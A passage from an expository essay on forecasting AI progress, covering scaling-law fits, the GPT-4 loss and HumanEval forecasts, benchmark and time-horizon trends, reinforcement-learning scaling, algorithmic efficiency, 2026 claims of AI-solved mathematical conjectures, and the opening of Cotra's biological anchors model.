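The corrected law had errors too. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed part of the 2022 data and judged the published error margins implausibly narrow. Their fit put the irreducible loss at about 1.82 instead of 1.69. The two fits give losses for Chinchilla that differ by only 2 percent, but their estimates of how much of that loss further scaling could remove differ by more than a third. Training runs of the size already tried barely help show which fit is right, while forecasts far beyond that size depend heavily on it.

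### The forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts. For the first, researchers fitted a power law with an irreducible term to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, they used this curve to predict its final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. The actual loss fell almost exactly on the curve.

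The second forecast concerned a skill. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and a model passes a problem when its program works. From models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the researchers fitted

−(average of ln pass rate) = a·C^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, and each hundredfold increase in compute halves the negative logarithm. The pass rate then rises from 1 percent to 10, 32 and 56 percent. The gains are uneven, although the quantity in the formula falls along a smooth curve.

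OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. Forecasters can't extrapolate from smaller models on such problems, because those models solve them so rarely that their pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate.

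On some tasks, extending the trend from earlier models would have wrongly predicted a decline. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking when a good bet happened to lose or a bad one happened to win. Earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 did far better than any of them.

These forecasts are impressive because they extrapolated a thousand to ten thousand times beyond the data. But OpenAI published them together with the outcomes, chose which ones to show, and did not disclose GPT-4's size or compute. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the calculation or tell whether other forecasts failed.

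### Why steady error can hide uneven skill

Many tasks require a long series of correct steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes n steps with probability p^n. For a 20-step task, a success rate of 80 percent per step gives about a 1 percent chance of finishing. Rates of 90, 95 and 99 percent give 12, 36 and 82 percent. An all-or-nothing score would therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise rapidly.

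A forecaster can sometimes undo this effect by measuring single steps or taking the logarithm of the pass rate, as in the GPT-4 forecast. The logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum, which tends to change more smoothly.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict from a model's loss, because the loss depends on the probability the model gives to the right answer, while the score also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong ones. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 10 percent and the most likely wrong answer 8 percent, while a larger model gives them 20 and 25 percent. The loss on the right answer falls from 2.3 to 1.6, but the larger model chooses the wrong answer. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues studied this effect in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). To predict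 the score, forecasters also need to predict how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change, which they can't get from the average loss.

A model may also become much better at a rare kind of text, such as long division, while its average loss barely changes. Two models with the same average loss can therefore have different strengths, especially if their training data differed.

### How accurate task forecasts have been

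*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 blog post, found that a language model's improvement on a task from one size to the next barely predicted its improvement at the following size. For Google's PaLM, the gain from 8 to 62 billion parameters explained only 4 percent of the variation across tasks in the gain from 62 to 540 billion. For Gopher, the correlation between successive gains was about zero.

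This is a severe test because it compares changes in scores instead of the scores themselves. Both gains depend on the middle model's score, so if that model scores too high on a task by chance, the first gain looks too large and the second too small, which pushes the correlation below zero. One commenter argued that a correlation of about zero may therefore hide some real predictability. Others objected that many tasks had only about 100 questions and that three model sizes are too few to show a curve. Similarly, in the chess data, compute accounted for the programs' ratings much better than for the changes in those ratings.

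*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined performance levels on 46 tasks, using results another team had published. Performance followed a simple function of the loss on only 18 of the tasks, or 39 percent. On the rest, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

The pattern also depended on details of the test. On one set of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell in one team's experiments but improved smoothly in another's, where the questions had a different number of answer choices. On a reading test, one group of models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range, but a trend appeared over a wider range. The 39 percent figure therefore applies to particular experiments and may not hold for tasks in general. Lourie and colleagues thought better methods might overcome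 some of the difficulties.

Later work has reduced the errors. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to predict a language model's later scores from its earlier ones and from its losses on individual tokens instead of their average. Its mean absolute error in predicting accuracy on 66 tasks was 1.99 percent, against 3.56 percent for a fitted S-shaped curve. It also worked on types of model and tasks absent from its training data. An average error this small would be good enough for many decisions, but the average can hide a few large misses, and tasks whose scores barely change can lower it because they are easy to forecast.

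How far a forecast extrapolates also matters. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests predictions at about 18 times the compute already used. If the compute for the largest models grows fivefold a year, as the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* estimates, an 18-fold increase takes less than two years. GPT-4's forecasters extrapolated much further, but on measures they had selected for their smoothness.

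*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) applies a formula like GPT-4's to the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Allowing more attempts makes rare successes visible and changes how well compute predicts the result. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) forecasts the best performance that developers can reach with a given amount of compute. Because many developers use their compute poorly, this limit is more useful than an average for judging what is possible.

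Carefully tuned small models can support good forecasts of how larger ones will perform. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. They varied training settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the best result at each scale. They found no usable law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per scale. With 64 combinations, a law appeared but gave weak forecasts, and with 256 its forecasts were accurate.

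Small models need this much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. About 8 percent of random combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28 percent at 134 million. Four random tries would find a good combination 28 percent of the time for the smallest model and 73 percent for the larger one. With too few tries, bad luck at the small scales distorts the curve. Lourie and colleagues warn that even with thorough tuning, small errors grow when a forecaster extrapolates the loss to much larger models.

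*Pixel is All You Need* (November 2026) measures the error at each step of a task, using models that solve problems by generating a series of images. The researchers fitted power laws to models with 7.6 to 130 million parameters, training each size five times, and then predicted the error of a model with 458 million. The actual error was 2 percent below the prediction on text problems and 8 percent above it on tracing curves. The larger model is only 3.5 times the size of the largest one used in the fit, but users might care about these tasks, and measuring each step avoids the all-or-nothing scoring of a final answer.

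### Scaling reinforcement learning

After learning to predict text, many models learn by *reinforcement learning*. They attempt problems, a checker scores the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. The score on such problems has a ceiling, so a power law for loss does not fit it directly. Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), used an S-shaped curve:

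R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, and Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B controls how steep the curve is. The fits exclude roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of training, because including results from that stage made them unstable.

In an invented example, R0 is 20 percent, A is 80 percent, B is 1 and Cmid is 10,000 GPU-hours. The pass rate is about 25 percent at 1,000 hours, 50 percent at 10,000 and 75 percent at 100,000. At a million hours, a straight line through these points predicts 99 percent, while the S-shaped curve predicts 79 percent. The three early points cannot be used to choose between the two, because the ceiling has little effect until the pass rate gets close to it.

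*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) confirms that both shapes fit well within the range of the data. On mathematics, both also gave reliable forecasts up to twice the compute used for the fit. Forecasts for coding and planning varied more because training was noisier. At fivefold growth a year, developers double their compute in only about five months.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) covers two computer-game environments, Starpilot and Craftax, rather than language models. It extrapolates much further, reporting accurate forecasts for runs with up to 100 times the compute. Elo ratings were much more predictable than raw game scores, which agrees with the experience in chess, where ratings followed a trend that forecasters could use. Although the overall trend was smooth, the best model size in Craftax did not rise steadily with compute, and developers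 would have to get that size right.

In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning uses compute very inefficiently. He relied on charts for OpenAI's o1 and o3, which solve problems by writing out long chains of reasoning. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised o1's score from about 33 to 66 percent. Letting the model reason with 100 times as much compute raised its score from about 20 to 80 percent. Ord estimated that matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in reasoning compute takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

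He then compared both with *pre-training*, the initial stage of learning to predict text. Earlier estimates suggested that 100 times the pre-training compute improved performance about as much as 1,000 times the reasoning. By his rule, matching that improvement would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. The first gains had added little to the cost of training because reinforcement learning began at about 1 percent of the cost of pre-training. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive.

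Some readers replied that companies have strong incentives to find more efficient methods, and that results may depend more on the training recipe and the quality of the problems than on the amount of compute. Others questioned his evidence that one company already spent as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, because the company's chart had no numbers. A reader who accepted his argument answered that hoping for a new method doesn't justify extending the old trend.

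Ord's slopes are rough estimates for the methods of 2024 and 2025. They come from a few charts, mostly of one kind of mathematics test, and OpenAI had removed the compute figures from those for o1. His point about cost is more secure because it requires only arithmetic. Even if a method's performance curve never changes, the method can improve quickly while it uses a small part of the budget and then slow down once it uses most of the budget, which a forecaster who looked only at the scores would miss.

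### Improvements that grow with scale

Better algorithms also lower the compute needed to reach a given loss. Ho and colleagues estimated that this requirement fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or nearly threefold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) later examined which innovations were responsible.

They measured each one by its *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to match the older method. To do this, they replaced the components of a small modern language model with older versions, one at a time. Most of the gains were less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the innovations together gave only 7.9 because some of them overlapped, and both figures are far below 22,000.

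The team then compared designs at several scales. Before 2017, researchers often used the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The Transformer, introduced that year, lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. The LSTM needed more compute than the Transformer to reach the same loss, 7.9 times as much for a fairly high loss and 29 times as much for a lower one. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale because its loss fell faster as compute increased.

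If the reducible loss falls as C^(−a) for the old method and as C^(−b) for the new one, the compute-equivalent gain grows as C^(1 − a/b). If a is 0.08 and b is 0.10, a thousandfold increase in compute makes the new method's advantage four times as large, and a millionfold increase makes it 16 times as large. Measured efficiency can therefore keep rising without any further inventions.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 2023 budgets and estimated a 352-fold gain from the change of design. Moving from Kaplan's balance of model size and training text to Hoffmann's contributed a further factor of 3.7, and the remaining innovations contributed 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,360, with the first two accounting for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. The earlier estimate is 6.5 times larger, and better data and untested innovations might explain the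 difference.

Researchers who run only small experiments can therefore miss an important idea. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's rules gave nearly the same efficiency at the scales Kaplan's team tested, and differed clearly only at larger ones. An algorithm might even do worse than its rival in a small test and better in a large one. Researchers without much compute would discard it, and a forecaster who relied on their results would not predict the improvement.

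Comparing slopes instead of single results reduces this danger. The team trained several sizes of each design, so they could detect the Transformer's steeper curve with models of fewer than 30 million parameters. The careful tuning that Lourie and colleagues recommend should help too. But a slight error in a slope still becomes a large error in the forecast gain, and a small test cannot reveal an advantage that begins only at large scale.

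The figure of 352 has the same weakness, since it extrapolates from experiments on tiny models to compute budgets about a million times as large. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two innovations still accounted for most of the progress when they raised or lowered the difference in slopes by 25 percent. They acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. They did not themselves test data selection or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts also grew with compute. If those results are right, Gundlach and colleagues understate how much of the progress depended on scale.

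If compute stopped growing, much of the apparent progress in algorithms might stop too, which is a problem for forecasts that add the two trends as if they were independent. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at a small fixed amount of compute, better algorithms gave only about a 20-fold gain over the decade, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to Moore's law. Forethought adds that this dependence makes the past a weaker guide in both directions, because researchers with larger compute budgets may find useful algorithms that nobody can detect today.

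### Forecasts of benchmark scores

People have also forecast scores on *benchmarks*, or standard test problems, without fitting a scaling law. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores as of June 2022. They expected 57 percent on MMLU, and the best model scored 67.5. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected about 13 percent, up from 7, but Google's Minerva scored 50. Minerva had extra training on scientific text, wrote out its reasoning, and attempted each problem many times, then chose the most common answer. The forecasters had underestimated how much several known techniques could achieve together.

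Forecasters in a larger tournament in 2022 also underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median specialist said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2035. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that level in July 2025. These misses are not independent of Steinhardt's, because all of them concern mathematics and the same wave of progress.

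Scores on a single benchmark can also rise much faster than past results would suggest. ARC-AGI-1 consists of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020 and GPT-4o scored about 5 percent in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent. A straight line through the first two scores would not have reached that level until about 2080. o3 combined reinforcement learning with far more computation per puzzle, and OpenAI had trained it on some of the benchmark's public examples.

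The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index, so a sudden gain on one of them has only a limited effect. This makes the index better suited to extrapolation than a single benchmark, but a forecast of the index does not show which particular task a model will master next.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a more practical measure called the *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and stood at roughly an hour. Results from 2024 onwards suggested a doubling time closer to four months. Growing from an hour to a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, takes 7.4 doublings. The horizon would reach that length in mid-2029 at the slower rate, or in the second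 half of 2027 at the faster one. The trend since 2019 is less affected by noise but partly reflects old methods. The trend since 2024 reflects current methods but is based on few models.

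## Open mathematical problems attacked with computing power

A computer can quickly check a proof written in a suitable form, even if the proof was hard to find. In principle, it can therefore attack any conjecture by generating candidate proofs and checking each one. A forecaster needs to know how many candidates it would have to try. For decades that number was far too large to search, but in 2026 AI systems began to settle well-known conjectures, at costs from about $50 to several million dollars.

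### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a search procedure that works on any problem whose answers a computer can check. It runs every possible program and tests whatever each one produces. Shorter programs get more time, and each extra bit of length halves a program's share. If a program of ℓ bits can find and check an answer in T steps, the search finds an answer after about

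2^ℓ × T

steps. The factor 2^ℓ depends on the program but not on the size of the input. If a fast program for factoring exists, for example, universal search is already as fast apart from this constant.

The constant makes the procedure useless in practice. Suppose a computer performs 10^18 steps a second and the right program needs a million steps. The search takes about 13 days if the program is 60 bits long, but 40 billion years if it is 100 bits long, which is about a dozen characters of text. Ten times the compute lets the search reach programs only 3.3 bits longer, and a program that writes out a new proof is probably far longer than 100 bits. The performance curve therefore shows no successes at any feasible amount of compute.

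Anything that greatly reduces the constant could therefore turn a problem with no known method into one with a scalable algorithm.

In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin (2022) doubts that the constant has to be enormous. He points out that human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people prove difficult theorems, and he concludes that brains must contain some efficient and general way of guessing. Every wasted bit in a search's descriptions of its candidates doubles the time, so an efficient search needs a language in which good ideas are short. Levin leaves open whether any search algorithm comes within a factor of ten of the best possible speed on all inputs. His argument from the brain is suggestive, but it relies on the theorems people have proved, which are weak evidence about the ones they haven't.

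A language model trained on mathematics can make much better guesses than a search through all programs. If a model writes a correct proof with probability 2^−40 on each attempt, it needs about a trillion attempts on average. Training that raises the probability to 2^−10 reduces the average to about a thousand.

### Repeated sampling

If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

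1 − (1 − p)^k

With a p of 1 percent, 10 attempts give a 10 percent chance of success, 100 give 63 percent and 500 give 99 percent.

Progress on a set of problems is slower than this, because the easy ones fall first and the rest are harder. After k attempts on each problem, those still unsolved are mostly the ones where p is below about 1/k. If the share of problems with a success rate below x is proportional to x^a when x is small, the unsolved share after many attempts is approximately

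U = c·k^(−a)

where c is a constant. This is a power law, like the scaling laws for a language model's loss.

If a is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts roughly halves the share of problems left unsolved, since 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5. If 80 percent of 1,000 problems remain unsolved after one attempt each, 40 percent remain after 10, 20 percent after 100 and 10 percent after 1,000. The first attempt at each problem solves 200 problems in total, while the last 900 attempts at each solve only 100 more. The chance that the next attempt solves a given open problem also falls with each failure, to about 0.3 percent after 100. Under Laplace's rule, this chance falls in the same way, but with years instead of attempts.

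Bradley Brown and colleagues tested repeated sampling in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). On a set of real software bugs, one model fixed 15.9 percent with a single attempt each and 56 percent with 250. The drop in the unsolved share, from 84 to 44 percent, corresponds to a power law with an exponent of about 0.12, meaning each tenfold increase in attempts removed about a quarter of the remaining failures. In 2025 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues explained that the chance of failure on each single problem falls exponentially, but the overall failure rate follows a power law because many problems have very low success rates.

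These experiments used problems that people had already solved. A given model may be unable to solve some open problems however many attempts it makes, and the unsolved share would then level off above zero.

### Why the checker matters

Repeated sampling is useful only if someone can pick out the correct attempt. Brown and colleagues found that without an automatic check, common ways of choosing an answer, such as taking the most frequent one, stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

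A slightly unreliable checker is a serious problem when successes are rare. Suppose one attempted proof in 100,000 is correct, and the checker accepts one in 1,000 of the incorrect ones. It will accept about 100 incorrect proofs for every correct one, and running more attempts doesn't improve this ratio.

Mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement as written in Lean, so a person still has to check that this statement matches the intended problem. Writing a proof in Lean can also take a huge amount of work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an 18-page proof that grew to 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean.

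### Successes without a count of failures

Some early claims that language models had solved open math problems involved those posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model had instead found solutions already in the literature.

Some later claims were stronger. In May 2026 another OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 1 August the company published ten more results and said each had cost less than $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it had tried 20 problems in total, the cost per solution, including failed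 attempts, would be about $4,000. If it had tried 1,000, the cost would be about $200,000.

OpenAI also said that no one had made progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade. Experts found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, Scientific American reported. The results may still be correct, but they are weaker evidence that a model can solve a problem when no one has already published ideas that help solve it.

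### The FrontierMath Erdős set

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is an attempt to measure properly how often AI solves Erdős's problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues them, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 still open in August 2026. He had previously criticised using the full list to measure AI progress, because many of the problems that AI had solved were obscure and needed only a simple change to a known technique. For this set he looked for the hardest and most interesting problems, each worth a paper in a leading journal if a person solved it.

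Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours and no human help or internet access. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

The 3 percent score depends on the budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI first calculated Astra's spending using an older model's prices, and failed attempts actually reached about $550. Adamczewski and Bloom later excluded a solution that had cost $405. With a budget of $405 per conjecture instead of $300, Astra would have scored at least 3 of 68.

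Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets, and Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once. The table includes the benchmark run.

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
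| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra showed that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^n.

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, about 11 times as much as the benchmark run. The share of conjectures left unsolved fell only from 97 to 93 percent, whereas a power law with an exponent of 0.3 would have halved it. However, some of the money went to solving the same problems again, Epoch AI varied the budgets and the model's tools, and five solved conjectures are too few to fit a curve. Adamczewski and Bloom say these attempts show that spending more finds more solutions, and they want others to measure the effect systematically.

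The results also show that a few failures reveal little about any one problem. Epoch AI completed 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures, about three each, and none succeeded. Even if Astra had a 30 percent chance of solving a given conjecture on each attempt, it would fail three times in a row about a third of the time.

The requirement to use Lean probably makes the scores too low as a measure of mathematical ability, since a model may find an argument and run out of money while formalising it. Bloom's choice of problems also leans towards his own interests. The scores are still much better evidence than a list of announced successes, because he chose the problems in advance and the paper reports every failure.

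By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the set. OpenAI produced many of the new solutions with a newer model and released them together that month. A forecast based on how Astra's results improved with spending would have missed this increase. A better model can raise the success rate on many problems at once, much as a better algorithm did for factoring.

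### Navier–Stokes

On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The model's proof shows that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and proving this version counts as a solution under the official problem statement.

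*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how OpenAI set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium problem. The agents were copies of the model that worked independently and exchanged messages. About 100 of them first solved a similar question for fluids without viscosity in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the whole effort began. Writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours.

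OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents produced about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems, and Willison estimated that these would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. The 130 billion used on Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million at the same rate.

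This is the clearest case of a company using a very large compute budget to solve a famous problem, but it doesn't show forecasters how performance changes with compute. The attempts weren't independent, because people chose where to send the agents and passed useful ideas between groups. OpenAI also hasn't shown what 100 or 1,000 agents would have achieved on the same problem.

In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Martin Hairer said everyone agreed that this would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Human mathematicians were getting close to a solution, and rumours of their progress had prompted OpenAI to start working on it. The problem was therefore not a random choice, and a solution might have come fairly soon without a large compute budget.

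Lean accepted the formal proof, and mathematicians interviewed by NPR believed the result was correct, but they learned little from the dense 166-page paper. On 6 October Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge reported that the Lean code did not match the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) says Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs.

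### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October is more useful for estimating a success rate, because it includes a rough count of the problems attempted. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* notes that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, so they are closer to single samples than the Navier–Stokes proof was.

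Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a crude success rate of 9 percent. A group may contain several problems or only partial progress on one, and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. Outsiders also don't know how it chose the 4,000 problems, so they can't tell how many were easy or neglected.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version at that point, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. It had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish the results, but Exame notes that this was not an endorsement of the proofs. The group asked AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that researchers cannot use.

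OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the compute used on each problem. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat the claims about single agents as unverified until others can replicate them. His objection is about how the model found the proofs, which matters for forecasting the compute required even if every proof is correct.

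### Later claims

Companies and mathematicians announced several more major results in the following weeks. The table gives their reported status in late November 2026.

| Claim | Announced by | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| Kakeya conjecture in every dimension | OpenAI, 26 October | Published for experts to study |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | OpenAI, 26 October | Published for experts to study |
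| Yang–Mills theory exists | OpenAI, 26 October | Accepted by five physicists on 10 November |
| Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, 20 November | Lean proof, with conflicting reports on outside checks |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, 20 November | No outside check reported |

The Yang–Mills result is half of another Millennium problem and concerns the equations behind much of particle physics. OpenAI convened the five physicists, who checked that the formal statement matched the problem. They said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not published.

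The Riemann hypothesis was Armstrong and Sotala's example of a problem that needs insight, so a proof found with an AI system would be an important test. Alpöge said he chose the approach and Anthropic's model Claude supplied key steps, some of which he did not yet fully understand. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the proof. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that nobody outside the team had yet said they had confirmed that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis. The mathematician James Maynard was 98 or 99 percent certain that the proof was correct. The claim is probably right, but it is too early to treat it as settled.

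### Forecasting the count and the date

A forecaster may be able to predict how many problems in a large set AI will solve, but not which ones. Suppose a model has a 9 percent chance of solving each of 4,000 problems, and the outcomes are independent. The expected number of solutions is 360, with a standard deviation of about 18, so the count will usually fall between about 325 and 395. For any one problem, the forecaster can say only that the chance is 9 percent.

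In practice, the outcomes are not independent. Seven of Bloom's 68 problems concern Sidon sets, in which all sums of two members are different, and he says a single new insight could conceivably solve all seven. A new model also changes the success rates across the whole set. Forecasting next year's count therefore requires a forecast of the models as well as the budget, and the record from August to October 2026 is too short to provide one.

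Success rates on the hardest problems are especially hard to estimate. If a model fails 1,000 times, its chance of success per attempt is probably below 0.3 percent, but it could be one in 10,000, one in 10 million or zero. At $300 an attempt, a solution would cost an average of $3 million if the chance is one in 10,000 and $3 billion if it is one in 10 million. No budget would be enough if the chance is zero, as it would be, for example, if the conjecture can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms of mathematics.

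Experts can sometimes reduce this uncertainty by looking at partial results. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says the Yang–Mills existence proof built on a complicated programme that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten thinks ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s, which suggests the problem mainly needed more labour. He knows of no comparable starting point for the other half of the problem, showing that the theory predicts no massless particles. He guesses that a solution is "pretty far off", but acknowledges that this might sound foolish and gives no date.

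## Whether general AI already has a scalable method

Forecasts of when general AI will arrive differ by decades, partly because forecasters disagree about whether present training methods would produce it with enough compute. If those methods would work, the date depends on how much compute they need and how soon developers can afford it. If a necessary idea is missing, more compute may not help, and forecasters have to rely on how long problems such as mathematical conjectures have stayed open.

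### Dates offered without a performance curve

Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 study drew on 257 published predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The oldest came from 1950. More than a third of the dates fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction, so the expected arrival kept moving later.

Forecasters can consistently predict general AI in "about 20 years", whatever the date, if they assume it has a constant chance of arriving each year. But with a half-life of 20 years starting in 1960, the chance that general AI would still not exist in 2012 was only about 16 percent. Its absence was therefore evidence, though not proof, that such forecasts were too optimistic.

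Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predicted dates looked much like those of non-experts. AI Impacts later traced this finding to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column they had read as marking experts recorded how each person justified their prediction. AI Impacts found that people working specifically on general AI tended to give earlier dates than other AI researchers. Their earlier dates might reflect better information, but people who think a goal is close are also more likely to work on it.

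Hans Moravec based his AI forecasts on hardware. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated that a humanlike computer needed 10 trillion operations a second, which a $10 million supercomputer would provide before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) has an imaginary Moravec promise strong AI by about 2010. Readers objected that Moravec had forecast only the hardware for that date, and that one passage in *Mind Children* put human equivalence 40 years away, in 2028. Supercomputers did pass his threshold before 2010, but nobody knew how to turn that much computing power into a humanlike program. Moravec had a good trend for computing power but none for AI performance.

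### The biological anchors model

Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much compute this would take with the methods of 2020, then projected when someone could pay for it.

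Her main formula for the compute is

training compute = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, the time it needs to process as much as a person does in one second. Cotra's central estimate was 10^16, ten times her estimate for the human brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14, and K·P^α is the number of training examples. The exponent α is about 0.8, so the number of examples grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters.

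H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. When a model predicts the next word, it gets this feedback almost at once. If a model had to learn to run a company from the company's results, each example might take months or years. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

With a 30-second horizon and, for simplicity, one example per parameter, training takes 10^16 operations per second × 30 seconds × 3 × 10^14 examples, or about 10^32 operations. A horizon of 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours, takes a thousand times as many.

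Cotra used three horizon ranges and three other comparisons with biology. The weights in the table are hers, and the typical compute amounts come from Epoch AI's summary of her report.

| Anchor | What sets the compute | Typical operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
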